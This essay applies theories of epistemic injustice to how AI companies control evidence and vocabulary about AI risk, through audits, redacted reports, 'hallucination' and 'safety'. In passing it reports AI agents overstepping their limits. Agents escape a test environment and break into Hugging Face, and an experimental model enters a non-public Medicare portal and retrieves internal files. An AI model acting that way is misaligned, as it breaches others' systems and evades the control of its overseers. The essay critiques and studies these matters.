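# Epistemic injustice and corporate control of knowledge about AI risk

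## What AI firms know, and what it is to be wronged as a knower

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, meaning a person who can hold knowledge, pass it on and make sense of their own experience. Philosophers developed the idea from cases of racial and sexual prejudice, many of them set in courtrooms and workplaces. It may also apply to the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies hold most of the evidence about the hazards of their own products and supply many of the words that governments, journalists and researchers use to discuss those hazards. Whether this wrongs anyone as a knower depends partly on who has access to the evidence, and partly on definitions that philosophers wrote for quite different kinds of cases.

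### What the firms hold

Most obviously, AI firms have the models themselves, including those still in training and those they have decided not to release. They also know what data went into each model, how developers filtered it, and how they corrected the model afterwards. Firms keep the results of their in-house tests and a record of the safety problems that came up during development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, development problems and internal test results as critical information that developers have and outsiders lack, and treats this as a difficulty that would remain even if the science of AI were complete. For example, filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats, so an auditor who does not know what a firm filtered has a harder time judging the model's safety.

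Once a model is in service, the firm also collects logs of what people ask and what the model answers, user complaints, and internal incident records. It also knows things about itself that bear on risk. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had staff working at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. Nobody with only an ordinary subscription to the product could reconstruct such figures.

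Even so, the firms may not know how dangerous their systems are. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on published alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to pass them. But a firm has more evidence than anyone else and sees it earlier. According to Cotra, scientists elsewhere struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because of a "massive information asymmetry", while the claims that firms do publish are too general to confirm or refute.

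### What outsiders can see at the end of 2026

Outsiders can learn about AI models from the papers, risk reports and system cards (documents describing a model and the tests it went through) that firms publish, and anyone can question a released model. Most third-party assessments still rely on this public material, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Deeper access, which can extend to a model's internals and the firm's records, requires the firm's consent, and the firm can then substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' reports.

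An incident in 2026 illustrates how little access outsiders can get to what AI firms know. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove anything non-public from their report. No mandatory reporting rule applied. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines these narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

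Cotra, who worked on the resulting report, is more satisfied with it. Although the investigators did not share their prompts or code, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the published evidence about as well as they can. Both assessments may be right. A small team working under restrictive terms can still publish plenty of evidence, so readers can check its reasoning about the seven questions, but they cannot find out what an eighth question would have revealed.

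METR's work at Anthropic went deeper but met a different limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret it, so readers have little reason to think it contains a clear answer.

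The public and outside evaluators sometimes read different versions of the same report. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had a public and a private version. The public version, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the private version, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low. It also found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The two versions differ little numerically, but the public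 one omitted the possibility that the true figure exceeded two, which would have helped readers judge whether the company had reached its own threshold.

The terms of external reviews vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Their agreement let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company was checking the text.

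### Being disbelieved: the trial of Tom Robinson

An unused veto is still a form of power. Miranda Fricker (2007) illustrates the general point with a traffic warden, whose ability to issue fines affects how people park even when no one gets a ticket. The example comes from *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of the book that gave the field its name and main terms. Fricker is mainly concerned with power over who counts as a source of knowledge, especially when that power depends on shared ideas about what women, black people or the working class are like. Hearers have to judge quickly how far to trust a speaker, so they use social stereotypes, some of which are reliable enough. But when a stereotype carries a prejudice against the speaker, the hearer gives them less credibility than they deserve. Fricker calls this testimonial injustice.

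The central example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young black man, Tom Robinson, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and that Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident with machinery. This evidence should clear him, but almost anything Robinson can say or do counts against him. Ewell had tried to kiss him. If he tells the court so, the jurors will hear a black man slandering a white girl, and if he doesn't, he gives up his defence. He ran from the house, which the prosecutor treats as a sign of guilt. When the prosecutor asks why he did odd jobs for her without pay, Robinson says he felt sorry for her. The answer badly damages his case, because in that town a black man may not pity a white woman. The all-white jury convicts him,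 and before any appeal he is shot in the back and killed at a prison fence.

Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson, rather than convicting a man they privately think innocent. Prejudice distorts how they perceive him, so they fail to believe him even though the evidence supports him. This is why Finch ends his speech by muttering, "In the name of God, believe him." The failure is both epistemic and ethical, because the jurors miss a truth that was available to them and insult Robinson's standing as someone who can know things and tell them.

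Speakers can suffer this without giving legal testimony. Fricker's later essay, *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), extends the idea to people who air an opinion, suggest a possibility or ask a question as part of a shared inquiry. Prejudice then blocks evidence, doubts and criticisms as well as finished knowledge, and hearers stay ignorant of things they could have learned. This wider version matters for AI because much of what a company's critics can offer is doubts and questions.

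The definition is also narrower than everyday complaints about not getting a hearing, because it requires prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who discounts a man's views on a technical point in her field because a web page has led her to think he is a medic. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. He gets less credibility than he should, but the mistake is innocent and does him no testimonial injustice. Fricker thinks the same would be true if the mistake came from a hopelessly careless search, since such carelessness is not an ethical failing. Similarly, if an AI firm's staff discount an outside researcher's findings about the risks of its system because of an honest mistake about the researcher's expertise, the researcher is unlucky, but a charge of testimonial injustice would need evidence of prejudice.

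A speaker has a credibility deficit when hearers believe them less than their evidence and reliability warrant, and a credibility excess when hearers believe them more than that. Fricker says that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether an excess can itself be an injustice.

### Lacking the words: Carmita Wood

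The jury refused to believe Robinson, though he spoke clearly. Carmita Wood, whose case Clanchy (2023) describes in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, could not find words for what had happened to her. Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers and make sexual gestures where she could see them. The stress gave her chronic pain in one arm that doctors could not relieve. After the university turned down her request for a transfer, she quit in 1974 and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were "personal". The department refused her claim and then her appeal.

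In 1975 Wood went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting, but they needed a name for what had happened to them in order to advertise it, and someone proposed "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls what Wood suffered at the benefits office hermeneutical injustice, from the Greek word for interpretation. People suffer it when they are unfairly unable to understand or communicate an important experience because the shared concepts are missing or unsuitable. The unfairness comes from hermeneutical marginalisation, Fricker's term for having less than a fair part in making the concepts a society shares. Women had little say in the institutions that decided which behaviour at work was named, so the lack of a name for this behaviour was no accident. If the gap had arisen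 purely by chance, Wood would have suffered a misfortune but not an injustice.

Scholars disagree about how well Wood understood her own experience. Fricker says that Wood could not at first make full sense of it. Clanchy, following several other critics, doubts this because Wood chose to seek out a feminist group in particular, and rests the case on her failed conversation with the official, which few dispute. This milder reading is enough for the concept, since Fricker also describes people who fully understand their situation but cannot get it across to the one listener who matters. Joe, in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him and could explain it to nearly anyone, but the police have no box for it on their form. Whole communities can be in a similar position when they have a rich vocabulary of their own that outsiders do not share.

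Fricker regards hermeneutical injustice as purely structural, with no individual perpetrator, which makes it somewhat difficult to accuse a particular company of it. However, a listener who resists a new concept out of self-interest does deserve blame for that.

### Missing concepts, missing facts and refused concepts

Ignorance can also persist where everyone has the concepts they need. British films about the Second World War left out the black Caribbean and African soldiers who had fought in it, and white audiences largely forgot about them. Fricker uses this case to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of concepts. The loss of this knowledge may be a grave wrong, but it is not a hermeneutical injustice, because British people still had every concept required to know that black soldiers had served.

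Much of what AI firms keep to themselves falls on the same side of this distinction. Policymakers know what training data is but not what it contains. Philosophers call such wrongs distributive epistemic injustice, meaning an unfair share of goods such as information, education or expert advice. In 2007 Fricker declined to treat credibility as a good to be distributed, arguing that it is not generally scarce and that the evidence already determines how much each speaker should get. Information about an AI company's products is different, because one party can have it and keep it from others.

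*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) places a related idea, the philosopher Keith Harris's concept of epistemic domination, in this distributive group. Epistemic domination occurs when one party can control what evidence is available to another. This description fits the redaction rights above fairly well, but it does not by itself establish a wrong. Parents have the same control over small children, and Harris does not object to it where the child benefits. Nor is every gap in public knowledge a loss. Fricker opens the 2016 essay with things that people are better off not knowing or have no business knowing, such as criminal techniques. An AI firm can use that point to defend withholding its model's answers to questions about pathogens, but it is harder to use it to defend withholding headcount.

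Sometimes a less powerful group already has adequate concepts, but others refuse to use them. The philosopher Kristie Dotson named this contributory injustice. As a result of the refusal, what the group could have added to common knowledge is lost. Gaile Pohlhaus calls the attitude behind it willful hermeneutical ignorance, the refusal of powerful knowers to learn or use concepts that less powerful ones have developed. Unlike a structural gap, both involve people who refuse to use available concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* presents each as a proposed third type, alongside Fricker's two.

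### Injustice by AI systems and injustice by AI firms

Most writing on AI and epistemic injustice concerns what the systems do to people. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) distinguishes four ways in which generative models do harm, from repeating prejudices in their training data to giving speakers of different languages unequal access to information. Mollema's taxonomy, which brings the literature into one scheme, also deals mainly with the effects of algorithms and chatbots, though it includes the failure to properly credit people who label data, a wrong that no algorithm commits. With injustice by AI firms, the possible wrongdoer is an organisation, and the wrong lies in how it treats people who know, or need to know, something about the hazards of its products. A company could sell a fair chatbot and still dismiss the people who report that it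 harmed them.

The nearest parallel in this literature is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which Kay and colleagues use to introduce Fricker's ideas. The city changed its water supply to a polluted river, and residents soon reported discoloured water that smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed the complaints and concealed an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. The country took notice only after academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. The officials committed two different wrongs at the same time, disbelieving witnesses to a hazard and withholding evidence about it.

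### Four positions

These concepts support three accusations against AI firms. The first, which is closest to Carmita Wood's case, is that firms wrong the public by controlling the concepts of AI risk, so that people lack a fair say in making the terms they need to understand what is happening to them. The second is that secrecy about models, tests and incidents distributes knowledge unfairly, because those who bear the risk cannot see the evidence for it. The third, which draws on Dotson and Pohlhaus, is that critics and affected communities already have adequate concepts and firms refuse to use them. Defenders of the firms reply that much of the secrecy is justified, since disclosure can help attackers and rivals, and that insiders deserve more trust because they know more.

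The first disagreement is over whether the charge of epistemic injustice makes sense here. Fricker located this wrong in the prejudices of hearers or in the structure of society, and it is disputed whether a company can commit it and whether the public at large, which includes many powerful people, can be its victim. Other disagreements are more empirical. One is whether outside researchers are believed less than their evidence warrants, and industry insiders more. Another is whether a harm report, a first-hand or community account that an AI system caused harm, counts as evidence or is only an anecdote until someone has measured the effect. The choice of remedy depends on the answers, because opening a firm's test results to auditors does little for a user whose complaint the firm has no category for.

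## The case that firms wrong the public by controlling concepts

The accusation that AI companies control the concepts of AI risk follows the pattern of Carmita Wood's case: people who have little part in naming things may be unable to explain what has happened to them. It runs as follows:

1. To understand what an AI system has done to them, and to explain it to an official, a court or the company, people need suitable concepts.
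2. The companies that build the systems contribute far more than their share to the concepts in general use.
3. Members of the public, including people whom the systems harm, have very little part in making those concepts.
4. As a result, some people cannot understand or communicate the harm that AI does to them, and this is unfair to them.

Few would dispute that people need concepts, and there is fair evidence that companies make an outsized share of them. It is harder to show that companies wrong the public by doing so, because a company could supply nearly all the concepts in its field and they could still be good ones.

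### Who supplies the words

Fricker would expect companies to have a large share in shaping the concepts that everyone in a society uses, because those concepts tend to reflect the experience of powerful groups, who are "over-contributors" to them. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* applies a similar idea, narrative power, to AI. A company has narrative power when it can make its preferred language seem natural, through storytelling and prominence, and can shape what researchers study.

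Officials have helped give AI companies this power. In September 2023 the US senator Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting on how Congress should regulate AI, and 13 of the 22 reported guests were chief executives of technology companies. A White House roundtable a year later included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but nobody from universities or civil society. Companies also dominate research. In 2023 they released 51 major machine-learning models, while universities released 15 and relied on private firms for computing power. According to AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, AI firms also do a large fraction of AI safety research and have become less open about the results.

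Guest lists are only indirect evidence about concepts, though. They show whom politicians listened to, but a senator can take a chief executive's advice and still describe the problem in someone else's terms. The White House roundtable was also about AI infrastructure, which these firms build or use, so they had a practical reason to be there.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, traces how the idea of existential risk from AI entered politics. American officials in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 wrote about the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about the risk of extinction, and by September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating its words. Kayser-Bril thinks companies promoted the idea because it made discrimination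 and deepfakes look minor while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and because it suggested that only the makers of such dangerous systems could handle them.

The timing fits, but many academics also signed the letter, and philosophers were writing about AI and human extinction years before either company existed. The worry has also become less speculative since 2023. OpenAI agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Company leaders helped bring the concept into politics quickly, but they did not invent it, and its rapid spread isn't evidence that the concept is bad.

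Much of what companies control is information rather than concepts. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe four practices by which developers can shape what others know about risk. Firms can influence which research takes place and how (information generation). They can control who sees the results, both inside and outside the company (visibility). They can affect how people interpret evidence and how far they trust it (perceived credibility). They can also avoid or limit recognition that a risk exists (acknowledgment).

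Visibility concerns only facts. A company that hides a test result doesn't take a concept away from anyone, and Fricker treats suppressed facts as a different problem from suppressed concepts. Generation also mostly concerns facts, but some concepts come from research. Morgan (2024) recounts in *Hermeneutical disarmament* that the sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined "emotional labour", the work of managing one's own feelings to please customers, after extensive fieldwork. A company that decides who can study its users also decides who gets the chance to notice something similar.

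Perceived credibility can depend on concepts, since readers may judge a false output differently if they think of it as a defect rather than a quirk. Acknowledgment can involve either facts or concepts. A firm may withhold a fact by denying a risk it knows about, or it may lack a category for recording a complaint, like the police whose form had no box for Joe's stalker. Ezell and Bucknall's scheme describes what developers can do and may have incentives to do, not how often they do it.

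### From Carmita Wood to Joe

Fricker's cases of hermeneutical injustice range from maximal to minimal, depending on how many people the sufferer can make understand. Wood's case is at the maximal end because, on Fricker's reading, she did not fully understand her own experience. Joe's is at the minimal end because only the police failed to understand him.

Midway cases involve a group whose members understand one another but cannot make outsiders understand them. Fricker's example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons saw the question as whether the country would accept or reject the newcomers. The immigrants already regarded themselves as British and had never believed that Britain had a choice about accepting them, so they did not experience hostility as rejection. White Britons lacked the concept of a black British citizen, and for a long time they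 resisted it.

Maximal cases are hard to find in AI. The most likely candidates are people manipulated by a chatbot. People overwhelmingly blame the company when a website tricks them with a deceptive design, which researchers call a dark pattern. But when *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined dark patterns in chatbots, some participants blamed the company, some blamed the model as though it were an independent agent, and some blamed themselves.

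Wendy Sanford, another of Fricker's examples, also blamed herself for the depression she suffered after giving birth in the 1960s. She and her husband saw it as a personal deficiency until she came across the term "postpartum depression" at a workshop. Some chatbot users who blame themselves may similarly lack a concept for what happened to them. Others may understand what the chatbot did and think they should have been more careful, so self-blame is weak evidence of a missing concept.

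A midway case would require a group with its own word for a harm, one that outsiders do not use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that critics have accused chatbots of "careless speech" for producing convincing falsehoods. But that term comes from academics, who have far more access to journals and newspapers than Caribbean immigrants had in the 1950s.

Many people with a complaint about AI are probably in a position closer to Joe's. They can tell a friend or a journalist what happened, but the company or agency that could put it right has no procedure for dealing with it. This is a real disadvantage, but Fricker describes Joe's marginalisation as vanishingly small, so the comparison with him is not enough to support an accusation against a whole industry. Accounts of hermeneutical injustice that do not require a missing concept can provide more support.

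### Injustice without a missing word

Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that philosophers have focused too much on missing concepts. Falbo uses the case of Brock Turner, a Stanford student swimmer who raped an unconscious woman, Chanel Miller. Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's sporting and academic achievements, a friend wrote that he was not a monster, and the judge sentenced him to six months in jail. Miller knew that Turner had raped her, and everyone understood the accusation. But many people imagined rapists as strangers or deviants, and they also had the idea of a "golden boy", a privileged and talented young man who could do no wrong. So although they had the concept of rape, they failed to apply it to what Turner did, just as people can know what fruit is without realising that an avocado is one.

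Falbo calls this positive hermeneutical injustice, because it results from the presence of a distorting concept, and calls Wood's kind negative. A company's word would cause positive hermeneutical injustice only if it stopped people from applying a more accurate word they already have. A politician who worries about extinction can still recognise discrimination, so the existential-risk case looks more like competition for attention.

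"Misalignment" is a better candidate. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that when older AI programs did something their developers had not intended, people called it a bug, whereas now they call the system misaligned. A bug is a defect that the developer should fix, but misalignment can sound like a difference of values between two parties. The new word is partly justified, because nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line, so there may be no faulty line to correct. But people who have learned to talk of misalignment may be slower to ask why a company released a defective product.

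Other philosophers think the problem is too many concepts. Hermeneutical excess occurs when a society adopts concepts that correspond to nothing real and that obscure a marginalised group's experience, even though a good concept for that experience already exists. Some American colleges, for instance, adopted the term "nonconsensual sex" for sexual activity with someone unconscious or semiconscious, which let them treat rape as a breach of the honour code, like cheating. On this account, the unfairness is that the powerful have too large a part in making concepts, even if nobody has excluded the weak. That would help the case against AI companies, since their large share is easier to show than the public's exclusion. But the account requires a concept that corresponds to nothing real, and most of the disputed AI terms refer to something real, such as the confident falsehoods that chatbots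 produce.

Hermeneutical sabotage occurs when powerful people actively maintain or worsen the concepts that their society uses to understand a marginalised group. They may distort words that the group itself developed, or introduce prejudiced new ones. For example, when people come to associate the term "asylum seeker" with a prejudice, those who need it to explain their situation can no longer convey everything it used to mean. Sabotage can be unintentional, so an accuser need not prove intent. But it requires a marginalised group, and chatbot users are not one, although some people harmed by AI systems may belong to one.

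Morgan's idea of hermeneutical disarmament has fewer conditions. It happens when a word's meaning changes and someone becomes less able to understand or communicate something, because no other word expresses it as well. For example, many people now use "emotional labour" for housework, childcare and other unnoticed work that women tend to do. Morgan imagines Bella, who works with customers and knows only this newer meaning. She struggles to stay friendly when customers are rude and concludes that she is ill-suited to the job, so she misses the chance to join her colleagues in asking for recognition and pay for the effort.

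Nobody seems to have planned this change, but people sometimes take words on purpose. Murray Rothbard, a defender of private property, was pleased that his side had "captured a crucial word from the enemy". The word was "libertarian", which anarchists opposed to private property had used for themselves. Most changes of meaning do no such harm. "Meat" once meant food in general, and English speakers lost nothing when its meaning narrowed, because they still had "food".

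Disarmament can occur without prejudice or bad intentions, so the concept is relatively easy to apply to AI. For the same reason, showing that disarmament has occurred does not by itself establish an injustice. Morgan treats it as a harm that may or may not involve wrongdoing, and suggests that people with a large platform have reason to consider how their changes to language affect others.

### How "safety" changed its meaning

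"Safety" fits Morgan's description fairly well. Engineers traditionally call a system safe when it will not harm people or its surroundings, judged against a level of risk that society has agreed to tolerate. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life. He thought that technologists in a democracy should calculate the risks and let others decide which to accept.

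Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have abandoned this meaning and now confuse "safety" with alignment and with what a model can do, and that nobody has agreed on a tolerable level of harm. They make the same complaint about "red-teaming" and about "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They call this safety revisionism and worry especially about its effects on military systems and critical infrastructure.

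Suppose an engineer tells a parliamentary committee that a model is not safe, meaning that nobody has set a limit on the risk and shown that the model stays within it. If committee members think a safe model is one that refuses dangerous requests and does well in the company's tests, they could reply that the company has already published its safety results. The engineer can explain the difference, but Morgan still counts this as a harm when the explanation takes longer than the audience will listen.

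Still, engineers have kept the older meaning in their own standards, and most of the public never knew about numerical thresholds, so the loss falls mainly on specialists. Companies also share responsibility for the change with AI safety organisations, according to Khlaaf and Myers West.

### "Hallucination" and the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had done none of this, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI had broken the GDPR,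 the European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

The AI industry already had a word, "hallucination", for made-up output like ChatGPT's, as Fortune (2024) explained when noyb made an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth. The Decoder reported that OpenAI responded to the Holmen case by saying it was still reviewing the matter and was researching ways to improve accuracy and "reduce hallucinations".

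LaCroix and colleagues object to calling chatbots' false statements hallucinations, because a hallucination is a vivid perceptual experience and chatbots perceive nothing. Chatbots generate text that is statistically likely given their training data, and some of it is false. The word "hallucination" suggests that something has gone wrong in a mind, but researchers who are challenged on this can say they only mean a kind of random error. Using a word for its everyday associations while keeping a narrow definition to retreat to is what LaCroix and colleagues call "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". They also point out that people can say chatbots hallucinate without explaining themselves, but denying it takes a lot of explaining.

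If "hallucination" distorts in the way Falbo describes, people who use the word should be slower to think of defamation, but in Holmen's case they were not. noyb used both words in the same statement and described a progression from innocent mistakes to defamatory lies. OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), an automated entry in a database of AI incidents, also uses both. In BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen himself complains that the hallucination is damaging to him.

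Admittedly, noyb based the complaint on data accuracy rather than defamation, but a plausible reason is that defamation generally requires someone other than the victim to receive the false statement, and Holmen had found it himself. He was frightened that somebody else could read it and believe it.

There is a little more evidence that "hallucination" displaces "defective product". noyb never calls ChatGPT a defective product, even though it asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, which is much like asking a manufacturer for a repair. In response to the earlier complaint, OpenAI had said it could not correct the date of birth and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. It also relied on a notice telling users ChatGPT can make mistakes. Such notices may weaken people's sense that a company is at fault. A participant in *The Siren Song of LLMs*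 held both the model and the company responsible but thought the disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". However, product liability law deals mainly with injury and damage to property, so a lawyer might avoid calling a false story a "defective product" whatever the industry called it.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people blame AI or those behind it for its failures. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one in which people who read about AI failures involving a moral violation attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, respondents held developers and users jointly responsible for harm caused by machines and expected developers to pay more. People may therefore blame the machine morally and still expect the company to pay. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, suggests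 that users find hallucinations new and unsettling, yet many participants thought responsibility might lie with the code, the developers or the company. To isolate the effect of the word "hallucination", researchers could describe the same falsehood to some people as a hallucination and to others as a defect, then compare whom they blame.

ChatGPT now searches the internet when someone asks who a person is, and it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, although noyb says the false data may remain in the model. The Norwegian authority does not appear to have announced a decision by December 2026. Holmen's case belongs near the minimal end of Fricker's range, because he and journalists around the world understood what had happened. OpenAI could not give him what he wanted, and a better word for what had happened would not have changed that.

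### Who coined the terms, and whom they help

Researchers, not companies, coined many of the disputed terms. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced "artificial intelligence" in 1955, partly to attract funding for a summer workshop. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate history in robotics and decision theory. Opponents of AI companies can also spread ideas that help those companies. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that "AI" covers many unrelated technologies, and that moral panic about it encourages people to imagine a single autonomous agent. That picture fits the way the companies describe their products.

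A critic can reply that a word's origin matters less than who spreads it and who gains from it. Google, for example, describes its AI agents as having "a level of autonomy", and journalists then ask who is to blame when agents go wrong. LaCroix and colleagues call such ambiguity strategic when it has foreseeable effects that institutions reward, even if every speaker is sincere. This reply preserves the charge that the public has little say, but it weakens the one against companies in particular, because universities, journalists and investors share the blame.

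Technical vocabulary also helps people. "Hallucination" warns users that a fluent answer may be false, and noyb used the word in the title of its statement about Holmen. "Postpartum depression" is a medical term, and it relieved Wendy Sanford of guilt even though she had not helped devise it. Experts can therefore make concepts largely on their own without wronging the people who use them. But Sanford's doctors had not caused her depression, whereas an AI company that names a fault in its own product has a reason to prefer a milder word. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the company's choice, but the word may still help the person making the complaint.

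## The case that secrecy is an unfair distribution of knowledge

On several philosophers' accounts, hiding information about a hazard can be a serious wrong because it denies people a fair share of the information, even if it isn't hermeneutical injustice. Most of this work is about science, education and drug companies, so applying it to AI firms takes extra argument.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

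Fricker distinguished missing facts from missing concepts in a reply to the philosopher Charles Mills. Mills used "white ignorance" for the tendency of white people as a group not to know uncomfortable truths about the lives of their black compatriots. Even someone without racial prejudice may believe, for example, that black Americans generally had equal opportunities once slavery ended, because their society has suppressed the evidence against this.

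Fricker argues that most white ignorance, including Britain's forgetting of its black soldiers, is "a dysfunction at the level of belief and evidence" and so not hermeneutical injustice. She allows for an exception, since a society might suppress knowledge so thoroughly that the dominant group also loses the concepts it would need to regain it. Even then, the gap is unfair to the black people who cannot make themselves understood, but not to the white people who cannot recognise their own advantages, because it spares them from facing facts that threaten those advantages. Similarly, the professor who harassed Carmita Wood lacked the concept of sexual harassment, as she did, but this did him no injustice.

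Anyone who accuses an AI company of hermeneutical injustice has to show that a needed concept is missing and that its absence unfairly disadvantages the supposed victim. Secrecy about AI hazards often disadvantages people unfairly, since those who don't know about a risk may be the ones exposed to it, but it is much harder to find a missing concept.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, how much the Australian government spent on medicines for skin conditions. The model had trouble finding the answer. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), relaying OpenAI's own account, reports that the model then found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and ran commands and retrieved internal files while still looking for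 the figure. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

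According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it meant to finish investigating before telling the agencies what had happened, but concedes that it should have shared its early results. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'* (2026) quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that the company had taken "way too long".

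Australian officials had been unaware of the incident since June, but they did not need a new concept to understand it. The email explained that a model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, which is a data breach by any ordinary definition. Richard Marles, the defence minister, told the public that the model had "scaled the fence".

The breach arguably called for new concepts, but Services Australia could repair its server without them once it knew that something had got in and how. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes "a new kind of cyber incident". This description has some merit, because a hacker normally means to break in and nobody at OpenAI did. The government's review also uses fairly new categories. It recommends considering compulsory reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according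 to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), and the government is weighing a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. These concepts may help a court decide who is to blame.

The email reported a "security vulnerability", and staff spent the following days checking that the vulnerability was real. They might have moved faster if the email had been headed "data breach". But OpenAI and the agency both knew that phrase, and a few days are a small part of the delay. By OpenAI's account, the company did not notice the breach for nearly eight of the twelve weeks between the breach and the email, then knew about it for the other four while the Australian government did not.

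### What a fair share of knowledge would be

If those four weeks were an injustice, they were a distributive one. In 2007 Fricker set aside the unfair distribution of information and education because she did not think it "distinctively epistemic". The philosopher David Coady objected in 2010 that people call information and education epistemic goods for a reason, and that distributing them unfairly is therefore an epistemic injustice. Fricker came to agree, and now uses "epistemic injustice" for both kinds. She calls testimonial and hermeneutical injustice "discriminatory" to distinguish them from the distributive kind.

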